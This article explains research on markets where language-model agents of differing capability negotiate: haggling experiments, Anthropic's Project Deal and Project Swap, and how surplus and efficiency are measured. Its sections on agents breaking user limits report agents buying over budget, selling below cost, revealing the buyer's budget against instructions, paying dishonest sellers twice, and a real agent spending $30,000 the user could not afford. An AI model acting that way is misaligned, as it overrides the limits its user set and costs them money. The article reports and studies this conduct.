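# Market and Economic Simulations with Language-Model Agents of Differing Capability

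## What the experiments measure and why it is disputed

In market simulations with language-model agents, AI systems buy, sell, bid or set prices, usually with play money, while researchers record who ends up with what. A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act over many steps, such as making an offer, reading the reply, and then accepting, making another offer or walking away. Many of these studies deliberately put stronger and weaker models in the same market.

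Companies have already begun to use AI agents for real negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, mention that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Alibaba's Accio service negotiates supplier prices for its users. When both sides of a sale use agents, a difference between those agents can affect how much money each side makes. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about the size of the effect. Some expect a modest advantage in intelligence to win most of the wealth in a market, while others expect information, competition and rules to keep the advantage small.

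### Two expectations

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for a large effect. They expect agents to differ in capability, tools, computing power and data, and the better agent to tend to get its user better terms. People have always differed in this way too, but a person can strike only so many bargains in a day. An agent has no such limit, so the same small advantage gets used far more often. They compare the result to high-frequency trading, where programs trade shares in fractions of a second, and they fear "an ever-increasing digital divide".

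That argument has a gap, because repetition alone widens the difference in dollars but doesn't change the proportions. An agent that takes 55 cents of every dollar of gain has 55% of the gains after one deal and still has 55% after a million. An agent with a small edge ends up with *most* of the wealth only if its earlier winnings increase its share of later gains, or if the losers drop out.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other view. In 2025 they argued in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems themselves, so better technical design does not remove them. They contrast chess, where heavy computation gives a decisive advantage, with forecasting, where they argue that some error is irreducible and a well-trained human team with simple tools already gets close to that limit, leaving little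 room for a more capable forecaster to improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about AI's effect on society and about machines against people. Extending their argument to unequal agents in a market seems fair, because the seller of a used bike cannot work out for certain what the buyer would pay, even with unlimited thinking. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and it has critics. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

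The main question is whether extra intelligence keeps helping in markets, as it does in chess, or soon stops helping, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe in forecasting. The answer may well differ between haggling over a bike and running a factory.

### Splitting forty dollars

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a bike and the seller would accept as little as $40. Economists call these figures *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each party would still trade. The $40 difference is the *surplus*, the total gain the trade makes possible. At a price of $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $15. If they fail to agree, the whole $40 is lost.

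Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the buyer's reservation price is b, the seller's is s and the agreed price is p, the seller's *surplus share* is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s). The two shares always add up to 100%, and for the bike they are 62.5% and 37.5%. *Efficiency* is the surplus the parties realised as a percentage of the most they could have realised. A single negotiation over the bike scores 100% if it ends in a deal and zero if it doesn't. If eight out of ten such pairs reach a deal, efficiency is 80%.

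Outside the laboratory, both reservation prices are hidden, so these quantities are very hard to observe. In a simulation, the researchers assign the reservation prices and can calculate every share to the cent.

A seller can earn more by taking a larger share of the value in a deal or by creating more value. Raising the price from $60 to $65 moves $5 from the buyer to the seller and creates nothing. Saving a deal that would have collapsed creates $40 and may leave both sides better off. Finding a second buyer who values the bike at $100 also creates value, because the surplus rises to $60. When a study finds that the stronger agent "earned more", the first question is which of these happened, since only raising the price makes the other side poorer.

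Surplus share alone can mislead here because it counts only the deals that close. A tough seller who gets $72 for the bike, an 80% share, but scares off three buyers in ten has an average gain of $22.40 per buyer. A milder seller who always closes at $65 gains $25. The tough seller has the higher surplus share but makes less money, and cuts the buyers' average gain from $15 to $5.60.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, treat haggling as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Their main measure is the buyer's discount off the retail price, and a low discount counts as success for the seller. This is a reasonable way to score the price, but it doesn't measure whether the two sides reach a deal, so they also report deal rates and total profit.

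Deal rates also need careful interpretation. If the buyer values the bike at $80 and the seller needs $90, any sale makes at least one of them worse off. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately include 200 such cases in every 600 to test whether agents walk away when they should. A high deal rate is good only in the other 400, because every deal in these 200 is a mistake.

### What counts as "stronger"

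Researchers most often classify models by *capability tier*, a model's place in its maker's range. Liang and Xu, for instance, use a flagship, a middle and a baseline model from each of three companies, such as GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI. Each company's baseline model comes from the previous generation, so it differs from the other two in age as well as tier. The baseline models also differ between companies, since Google's can reason at length before answering and OpenAI's and Alibaba's cannot.

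Other studies vary strength in other ways:

- Size. Zhu and colleagues compare six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model that run from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
- Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much working-out a model does before it answers. Liang and Xu run GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high effort, which keeps the model the same and changes only how hard it thinks.
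- Benchmark rank, meaning a model's position on general tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. Liang and Xu argue that such leaderboards are poor predictors of what an agent is worth in a business negotiation.
- Results in the task itself. In one comparison Zhu and colleagues label DeepSeek-R1 "strong" and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models "weak" because of how they had done in the same haggling game. This can put a dollar figure on the gap. It cannot show that general ability predicts bargaining success, because bargaining success is where the labels came from.

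These measures can give conflicting results because an agent's quality has several parts. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, separate core intelligence, speed, reliability, tool use and disposition, and point out that these need not improve together. Disposition makes market experiments especially hard to interpret. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service, where users want politeness. A company that trains its flagship model to be agreeable could end up with one that scores highest on reasoning tests but concedes too much in negotiations. So a flagship's loss to a smaller model does not by itself prove that intelligence is worthless in markets, since the smaller model may just be more aggressive.

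List price does not settle which model is more capable either. When Bergemann and colleagues ran their tournament, OpenAI charged the same rate per token for GPT-4.1 and o3, although o3 reasons at length before it answers and OpenAI bills for that reasoning too.

### Who plays whom

In *self-play* a model bargains against copies of itself. Because neither side has the better agent, self-play is useful for measuring efficiency and how the model divides the surplus, but it cannot show which of two different models would get the better deal.

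When two different models are paired, the buyer and seller may not have equally good positions. In the game that Bergemann and colleagues built, the seller posts a listing price before the buyer makes any offer, and that price may pull the final price upwards. Zhu and colleagues have the buyer open instead. The usual remedy is a *role swap*, in which the same pair plays again with the roles exchanged. For example, model A might take 65% of the surplus as seller against model B, and B might take 55% as seller after the swap. The first run alone would exaggerate A's lead. Across both runs, the seller averages 60% of the surplus, and A averages 55% to B's 45%.

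That arithmetic assumes that role and model effects add up, but a model may be a good seller and a poor buyer. This is a reason to run every pairing again with the roles reversed. Bergemann and colleagues do so with five models, which makes 25 pairings including self-play. All 25 negotiate over the same 600 listings, so differences in the goods don't favor any model.

In a *mixed market*, many participants trade in one place, some with a stronger model and some with a weaker one. Researchers compare the outcome with that of a *homogeneous market*, in which everyone has the same model. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees, ran four markets in parallel. Two used only Opus, a large Claude model, and two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. The all-Opus markets are the baseline. If the total surplus is about the same in both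 kinds of market but Haiku's users get a smaller share of it in the mixed markets, the Opus agents have taken value from them. If the total is smaller in the mixed markets, Haiku may have missed trades that Opus would have found.

The last common design tests different models in one role while *background agents*, which run on the same model every time, fill all the others. *CoffeeBench* (2026) uses this design in a simulated coffee trade between two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, with a language model running each of the six firms. Because every tested model deals with the same background agents, the results can be compared directly.

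Rankings based on separate runs are also easy to misread. Suppose model X earns $10,000 in the open seat, and model Y earns $4,000 there in another run. X ranks above Y, but it took nothing from Y because the two never competed. The other firms' accounts help show where the extra $6,000 came from. If those firms earned $20,000 in total in both runs, X created the difference, perhaps by wasting less stock. If they earned $20,000 alongside Y but only $14,000 alongside X, X took it from them. However, a retailer can also take money from shoppers by raising prices, and the shoppers' losses don't appear in any firm's accounts.

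A ranking of this kind also depends on which other agents are in the market. A model that does well against mediocre background agents might have no advantage once its rivals upgrade too. Economists know the general problem well. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity* that adopting agents can be rational for each consumer and firm but still give a poor result for the market as a whole.

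### Size, growth and limits

Three questions matter for each experiment. How much more does the stronger agent take? Does its lead grow over time? What limits it?

The size of the advantage is meaningful only for agents in the same market and comparable roles, and it should be read alongside the efficiency figure. The gain from a single bargain is also limited. In the bike example, even the most skilled seller can gain at most $40 unless the buyer mistakenly pays over $80.

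It is harder to test whether an advantage grows over time, because most haggling experiments start every negotiation afresh. To measure growth, an experiment has to let money, stock or knowledge carry over from one round to the next, as when a trader reinvests its profit. Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility that early advantages compound in this way, through social connections as well as money. They also describe forces that could narrow the gap. As models become cheaper to run, weaker parties can afford better agents, and past some point a cheap model may be good enough for most everyday tasks.

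Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that limits how efficient bargaining can be. It applies when buyer and seller each keep their reservation price private and it is not certain that a trade is worthwhile. No set of rules can then guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both sides must join willingly, gain nothing by lying and receive no outside subsidy. The theorem already assumes perfectly rational traders, so smarter agents do not get around it. It does not limit how unequally the two sides split the gains from the trades that do happen.

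Competition affects the split between buyer and seller. If another seller offers the same bike at $55, the first can't expect to get $65. The trading rules also matter, since some leave much less room for skill than others.

People have also proposed limits from outside the market. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget for bidding on shared resources, but they acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better.

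## Simulated shoppers and shopkeepers with unequal models

A simple way to test agents of unequal capability is to have them haggle over one item at a time. In June 2025, Zhu and colleagues had an AI shopper and an AI shopkeeper bargain this way over ordinary consumer goods.

### How a negotiation runs

The researchers collected 100 real products (electronics, motor vehicles and real estate) with their list prices. Shops rarely publish what they pay for stock, so OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated each product's wholesale cost. A Toyota Camry, for example, has a list price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, exactly 80% of the list price.

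Both agents see the list price and the product's features, but only the seller sees the cost. The seller is told to get the highest price it can and never to sell below cost. The buyer is told to get the lowest price it can, to stay within a maximum budget, and not to reveal that budget unless it has to.

Each product appears in five negotiations, each with a different buyer budget. For the Camry, the budgets would be $32,394 (20% above the list price), $26,995 (the list price), $24,296 (halfway between cost and list price), $21,596 (cost) and $17,277 (20% below cost). The seller can make money only at the top three. At the lowest budget, any price would exceed the buyer's budget or fall below the seller's cost, so a good agent walks away.

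The buyer opens with a greeting, and the buyer and seller then take turns. After each round, GPT-4o picks out the seller's latest price and judges whether the buyer has accepted, has refused or wants to keep negotiating. If the buyer accepts, that price is final. If the buyer has neither accepted nor refused after thirty rounds, this counts as a refusal.

Nine models took part: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each played both roles against every model, including itself, on 50 of the products. With five budgets per product, that makes 20,250 negotiations.

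The main measure is the *price reduction rate*, the discount as a percentage of the list price. A Camry listed at about $27,000 that sells for $25,000 has a rate of 7.4%. The *deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a sale. For sellers, Zhu and colleagues also total the profit (price minus cost) over all completed sales and report it as a multiple of the worst seller's total.

### Who bargained best

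Overall, o3 negotiated the best prices, getting the biggest discounts as a buyer and making very small concessions as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini followed closely, and GPT-3.5 came last.

The profit ranking is different. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5 and R1 earned 12 times as much, while most models earned around 9.6 times as much. o3 ranked lower on profit because it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini also closed relatively few deals, despite having the highest average margin per sale. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals, but at thin margins.

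A figure like "13.3 times" makes the gap between sellers seem larger than it is, because GPT-3.5 kept so little on each sale that almost any competent seller would earn many times as much. The totals also add dollars across phones and houses, so a few houses can outweigh everything else.

The seller's model affected the average discount far more than the buyer's did. Switching between the best and worst buyer changed the discount by 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while switching sellers changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

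The public list price probably explains much of this. When two copies of R1 haggled, the buyer got about 6% off, so a weak buyer who simply pays the list price loses only about 6%. A weak seller can give away its whole margin, which on the Camry is 20% of the list price, and then sell below cost.

Models with greater general ability also tended to haggle better. Zhu and colleagues combined each model's results into one bargaining score, which had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.87 with a mathematics test, but only 0.53 with model size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, though, larger versions generally got better prices as both buyer and seller, whether they faced each other or R1.

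This is better evidence than labelling models "strong" by their results in the same game. But it comes from only a few models, and the older ones tend to do worse at everything, so the correlations cannot separate intelligence from other improvements in newer models.

### What the weaker side lost

To measure the cost of a mismatch, Zhu and colleagues treated R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak ones. They compared seven pairings on 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The last column below, calculated here from their discounts, shows what the seller would earn on an item with a list price of $100 and a cost of $80, the same ratio as the Camry.

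| Buyer | Seller | Discount off list price | Average price, against R1 vs R1 | Seller's profit on the $100 item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R1 | 6.1% | baseline | $13.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% | $17.01 |
| Qwen 7B | R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% | $16.86 |
| Qwen 14B | R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% | $14.92 |
| R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% | $2.65 |
| R1 | Qwen 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% | $6.91 |
| R1 | Qwen 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% | $8.73 |

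Weaker buyers paid the same seller up to about 2% more than R1 did. Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14.1% less.

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the 14% as lost profit, but it is the fall in the average sale price, from $1,423,090 to $1,221,980. The percentage loss of profit must be much larger, because the seller's costs stay the same when its price falls. On the $100 item, GPT-3.5 would earn 81% less than R1.

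A 2% price gap that few shoppers would notice could matter a great deal to a retailer choosing which agent to deploy. If a shop buys an item for $90 and sells it for $100, it earns $10, so a $2 change in price moves its profit by 20%. Even at the Camry's larger margin, a shop run by R1 would earn about 22% more from a GPT-3.5 buyer than from an R1 buyer, and the GPT-3.5 buyer would lose about half of its discount.

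These estimates are rough. They exclude every negotiation in which at least one pairing failed to agree, so they miss the money that agents lose by scaring off the other side. Because the average price is $1.4 million, real estate also dominates the percentage changes in price. Bergemann and colleagues found that weaker models' surplus shares and deal rates vary with the value of the item, while stronger models' stay stable, so a gap measured on houses may not hold for phones.

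The experiment cannot show whether the stronger agent's lead grows, because no agent keeps its winnings, remembers an opponent or buys more stock with its profit. For the same reason, it cannot test one feedback loop that worries Sharp and colleagues, in which a dominant firm's data improves its agents, the better agents attract more users, and those users provide more data.

The haggling game also covers only price. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents bargain over terms such as delivery speed, returns and lease length, where a good trade can benefit both sides. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding such trades. A stronger agent might therefore benefit both parties in a real purchase more than a haggling game can measure.

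### Agents that break the user's limits

Some failures cost users money however good or bad the opponent is. The clearest is a buyer that spends more than its user allowed, or a seller that sells at a loss. These are the rates Zhu and colleagues found, as a share of all negotiations:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
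| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The averages understate the worst cases. Buyers overspent only at the three budgets below the list price, where the smaller Qwen model did so in about one negotiation in five. As a seller, it agreed to a loss in almost 18.5% of negotiations with the poorest buyers. If a consumer product behaved this way, the people with the least money would face the highest risk of overspending.

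Overall, the models that bargained better made fewer costly mistakes. But GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget less often than o3 did, even though o3 got much better prices.

Some buyers paid more than the list price when they had money to spare. Often the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite its instructions, the seller raised its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted. R1, V3, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this. Other buyers, especially the smaller Qwen model on a low budget, kept pushing for a discount until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

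Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with bigger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest averages. They conclude that agents bargain less hard when they have more to spend. That may be true, but part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. A buyer with $24,296 for the Camry needs a discount of at least 10% to stay within its budget. Comparing the two highest budgets would be fairer, because neither requires a discount.

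Agents already overspend in this way outside simulations. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos, and it got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Users may have to bear such costs themselves. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that the retailer's March 2026 terms treat purchases by an authorized agent as the customer's own, although normal returns still apply. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher on the haggling study, told Stanford HAI that people should perhaps use shopping agents only to search for information.

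### What newer models have changed

The newest models in this experiment date from early 2025, and GPT-3.5 was already old then. The best current models have nearly stopped making the simple mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models tiny amounts of real digital money and had them buy data from simulated sellers on a fixed budget. Three of them, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, made no payment or budget errors and each failed only one of 80 tasks. The researchers work for BlockRun, which sells access to models, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

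Cheaper models still had serious trouble with dishonest sellers. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around such sellers, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna passed two. When sellers asked for a second payment for the same data, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Yet Sonnet passed every budgeting task. Following a user's spending limit and detecting a dishonest seller seem to be separate skills, and model tiers now differ mostly in the second.

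Extra reasoning also helps models obey cost limits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one seller negotiated with three buyers at once. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model broke the rule against selling below cost in 38.3% of negotiations with reasoning off and 3.9% with it on. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort never broke it.

Cautious instructions from a user can hide differences between models. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) varied how much freedom shopping agents had and tested whether they held back when the case for buying was weak. Under cautious instructions, all the models held back. Under permissive ones, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still did so almost every time, while the "mini" models almost never did.

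Later studies also found that some models get better prices than others. In Project Deal, which used real belongings, sellers using Opus earned $3.64 more for the same item than sellers using Haiku, according to Practical Ecommerce. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers and were scored from 0 to 1, with 0.50 for accepting the opening quote. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, so the difference came from price. The buyer's model can therefore matter more than it did in Zhu and colleagues' game.

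The evidence that larger or more capable models bargain better is less consistent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger models did better within Google's Gemini series, but found no consistent pattern across all the models it covered. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's highly capable flagship Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

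Prompts can outweigh all of these effects. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), buyers told to act happy reached a deal 28.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for neutral buyers and 0.4% for angry ones. Zhu and colleagues did little prompt tuning because they wanted to see how the models behave by default. Their rankings may therefore reflect each model's default manner as much as how well it could bargain with better instructions.

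## Anthropic's employee markets: Project Deal and Project Swap

In Zhu and colleagues' haggling game, the buyers were invented and no goods changed hands. Anthropic has twice run markets in which Claude agents traded for real people, who then handed over the goods. In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, employees sold belongings they no longer wanted. In the sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), they exchanged books. Both projects compared stronger and weaker models. Both also ran into the problem that an agent may lack information about what its user wants, which cannot arise when researchers invent the buyer.

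### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a *system prompt*, the instructions a model reads before it does anything else. After the market closed, Anthropic paid each volunteer the $100 as a gift card, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent.

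The market resembled the classified-ads site Craigslist but ran on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software gave the agents turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's or close a deal, in ordinary language with no set format. Once trading began, the agents did not consult their users, and the users could not step in.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only Run A was real, meaning that people later exchanged the goods. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but they did not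 know which run was real or how the runs differed.

One participant wanted a bike and asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy. In an all-Opus market, this agent posted an ad saying it had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some repair, for around $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Some sellers in Zhu and colleagues' game raised their price once they learned the buyer's budget, but this one came down by $10. In another run, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

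Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 come from the same developer and generation, so comparing them is a cleaner test of capability tier than Liang and Xu's comparison.

### Comparing each person with themselves

If participants had picked their own models, the comparison would have been nearly useless, because those who cared most about the game might have chosen Opus and also listed better items and given better instructions. Assigning models by coin toss removes this problem on average.

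With only 69 people, random assignment can still put most of the desirable belongings in one group. Anthropic therefore used *person fixed effects*, a method that compares each participant only with themselves.

Suppose Ana has a closet full of good stuff and Ben has a few old paperbacks. In Run B, Ana gets Opus and closes seven deals, while Ben gets Haiku and closes one. In Run C they have each other's model, and Ana closes five deals with Haiku while Ben closes three with Opus. Each of them closed two more deals with Opus, so two is the right estimate of its effect. The other four deals in the six-deal gap in Run B came from Ana having better things to offer.

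With this method, people who had the same model in both mixed markets add almost nothing to the estimate, because their model did not change. Anthropic counts 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the result for the number of deals depends on a fairly small group.

### What the stronger agent was worth

The table gives the main estimates. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

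| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | The two mixed markets |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | 1,150 listings in the mixed markets |
| Price of an item that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 44 items |
| Price when the seller has Opus | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 782 deals in all four markets |
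| Price when the buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | 0.015 | The same 782 deals |

The $3.64 gap from the previous section is an average over 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, through Opus in one and through Haiku in the other. The total gap is about $160, so a few expensive items can matter a lot. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. If it is among the 44, it alone accounts for nearly a fifth of the total. Opus asked $60 for the ruby and several interested buyers bid it up, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked it down, so much of the difference was already present in the asking prices.

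That comparison doesn't account for which model the buyer had. To separate the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model, Anthropic estimated both together using all 782 deals, again comparing sales of the same item. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice can contribute. The all-Opus markets help even though nobody in them used Haiku, because they add evidence of what each item normally sells for.

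The average price across the four markets was $20.05 and the median was $12. At the average price, an Opus seller earned about 13% more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid about 12% less than a Haiku buyer. The stronger model's advantage was much more similar for buyers and sellers than in Zhu and colleagues' game, probably because an item like a ten-year-old folding bike has no public list price to protect a weak buyer.

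The average participant in Run A made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that volume, moving from Haiku to Opus would gain one person only roughly $14 over the whole market from better prices alone, before counting the cost of running the larger model.

The two price effects also nearly cancel. If they are additive, a deal between two Opus agents should close about 23 cents higher than one between two Haiku agents. So if everybody upgraded, prices would barely change, but anyone who then went back to Haiku would lose two or three dollars per deal. This is a small version of the trap that Shahidi and colleagues describe.

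Anthropic estimates that having Haiku rather than Opus as the buyer's agent raised the price by $2.45. The gap in average prices is larger, at $5.55. Opus agents sold at an average of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents. The $2.45 estimate is more trustworthy because it compares like with like, while the two averages cover different goods and Haiku buyers may have gone for more expensive things.

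### Where the extra deals came from

Two extra deals per person is a large effect, since the average in Run A was about 5.4, counting both purchases and sales. But items listed by Opus agents were only 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, and this estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. Participants listed about eight items each, so 6.6 points is roughly half an extra sale per person. Most of the other one and a half deals must have been purchases.

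Making more purchases benefits a user only if they wanted the items. In the real market, where every agent ran on Opus, one participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found this funny and a little impressive, since Claude had worked out his taste so precisely from a short interview, but a person would probably not have made the purchase.

Some of the extra deals may also have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Every buyer had a limited budget, and a colleague who has just bought a lamp probably doesn't need another. The figure of 2.07 measures the gap between two groups competing in the same market, which can be larger than what each person would gain if the whole office upgraded.

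The deal counts are weak evidence on this, but they give no sign that Haiku agents shrank the market. The four markets closed 782 deals, 186 of them in Run A, so the other three averaged 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, so the mixed markets' total can't be calculated from these numbers. But the two mixed markets could have averaged fewer deals than Run A only if the other all-Opus market closed more than 224. If Haiku agents didn't shrink the market, Opus's lead came mostly from who got the trades and at what price, rather than from trades that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

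### What the participants noticed

Anthropic surveyed the 69 participants before revealing which run was real. Of these, 61 ranked the four runs from best to worst by what their agent had bought and sold, and 52 finished the whole survey.

People with the weaker agents, which ran on Haiku, barely seemed to mind. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Opus users were 0.217 points more satisfied with individual deals on a 7-point scale, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

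The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". The survey supports this less firmly than the headline figures suggest, because it included only 28 people. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 60% of all users preferred the stronger agent, a survey of this size would usually not detect that preference.

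The fairness scale may also hide some of what people felt. Each end of the scale meant that the deal was unfair to one of the parties. If the ends stood for seller and buyer, an Opus user who sold at high prices, bought at low ones, and saw that every deal had gone their way would rate the sales near one end and the purchases near the other, for an average close to 4.

Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs before asking for the rankings, so the owner of the bike could see that it had sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another. A popular explanation for the survey result, from *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), is that users can see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got. This describes ordinary commerce well, but it does not fit a survey in which participants saw both.

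A likelier explanation is that people cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. Someone whose Haiku agent found the right book and whose Opus agent found a slightly overpriced lamp has good reason to prefer the Haiku run. If this explanation is right, the participants understood their results well enough.

Ordinary users would be less able than these volunteers to tell when they had overpaid, since they would see one result instead of four. Overpaying is very hard to spot from a single purchase. A company on the other side of thousands of such purchases could easily measure the gap and choose its agents accordingly.

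Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, but Baronchelli also raises the case of people who have none, citing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language-model assistants chose between comparable products and papers. The assistants favored options described by a language model more than human judges did. A person who writes their own ad might therefore lose out before bargaining starts, and that gap could be larger than the one between Opus and Haiku.

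### Telling the agent to be tough

Some volunteers told their agents how to bargain. One asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another, who would be trading with coworkers, wanted to come across as nice. Anthropic had Claude read every interview and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After controlling for asking price, the difference was only about $1 and not statistically significant. Their items were not reliably more likely to sell (a difference of 5.2 percentage points, p = 0.43). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.778).

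The price a user names plausibly affects the result more than the tone the user asks for. Poor instruction-following doesn't seem to be the cause, because the cowboy stayed in character throughout. Some of the $26 may also be because the aggressive sellers owned more valuable things.

This part of the experiment is weaker than the rest because the participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for a ruthless agent may differ from their colleagues in what they sell, what they expect for it and how much they care about the outcome. The comparison also covers only the styles that a few dozen coworkers requested. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and other research, which found that prompting did affect how agents performed.

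### How far Project Deal's results reach

Anthropic assigned models at random, but agents chose whom to trade with and when. If an Opus seller finds the one colleague who badly wants the bike while a Haiku seller takes the first offer, the Opus price will be higher even if the two are equally good at haggling. Anthropic says that its estimates may therefore overstate the effect of the model.

The distinction hardly matters to the user, who benefits from a good buyer however the agent finds one, but it matters for predicting what would happen in other markets. Skill at searching helps a lot in a chaotic office market with hundreds of odd items, and much less on a site that already shows each seller the highest bid.

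The price estimates also exclude unsold items. If a Haiku agent asks too much or gives up and the item does not sell, that failure does not affect any average price. Such cases would make Haiku look better on price than it was.

There were only two mixed markets, and deals within a market are not independent. One early bargain can affect many later ones, for instance by using up a popular buyer's money. The 69 participants therefore provide less evidence than they would if each had traded in a separate market.

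The volunteers were Anthropic employees, and the company jokes that they had a "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI run part of their lives. This does not undermine the comparison between Opus and Haiku, since the same sort of people used both, but it makes the survey hard to generalize. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, and the figure for the general public could be quite different. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits from the finding that the larger one gets better prices, though less from the finding that users hardly noticed the difference.

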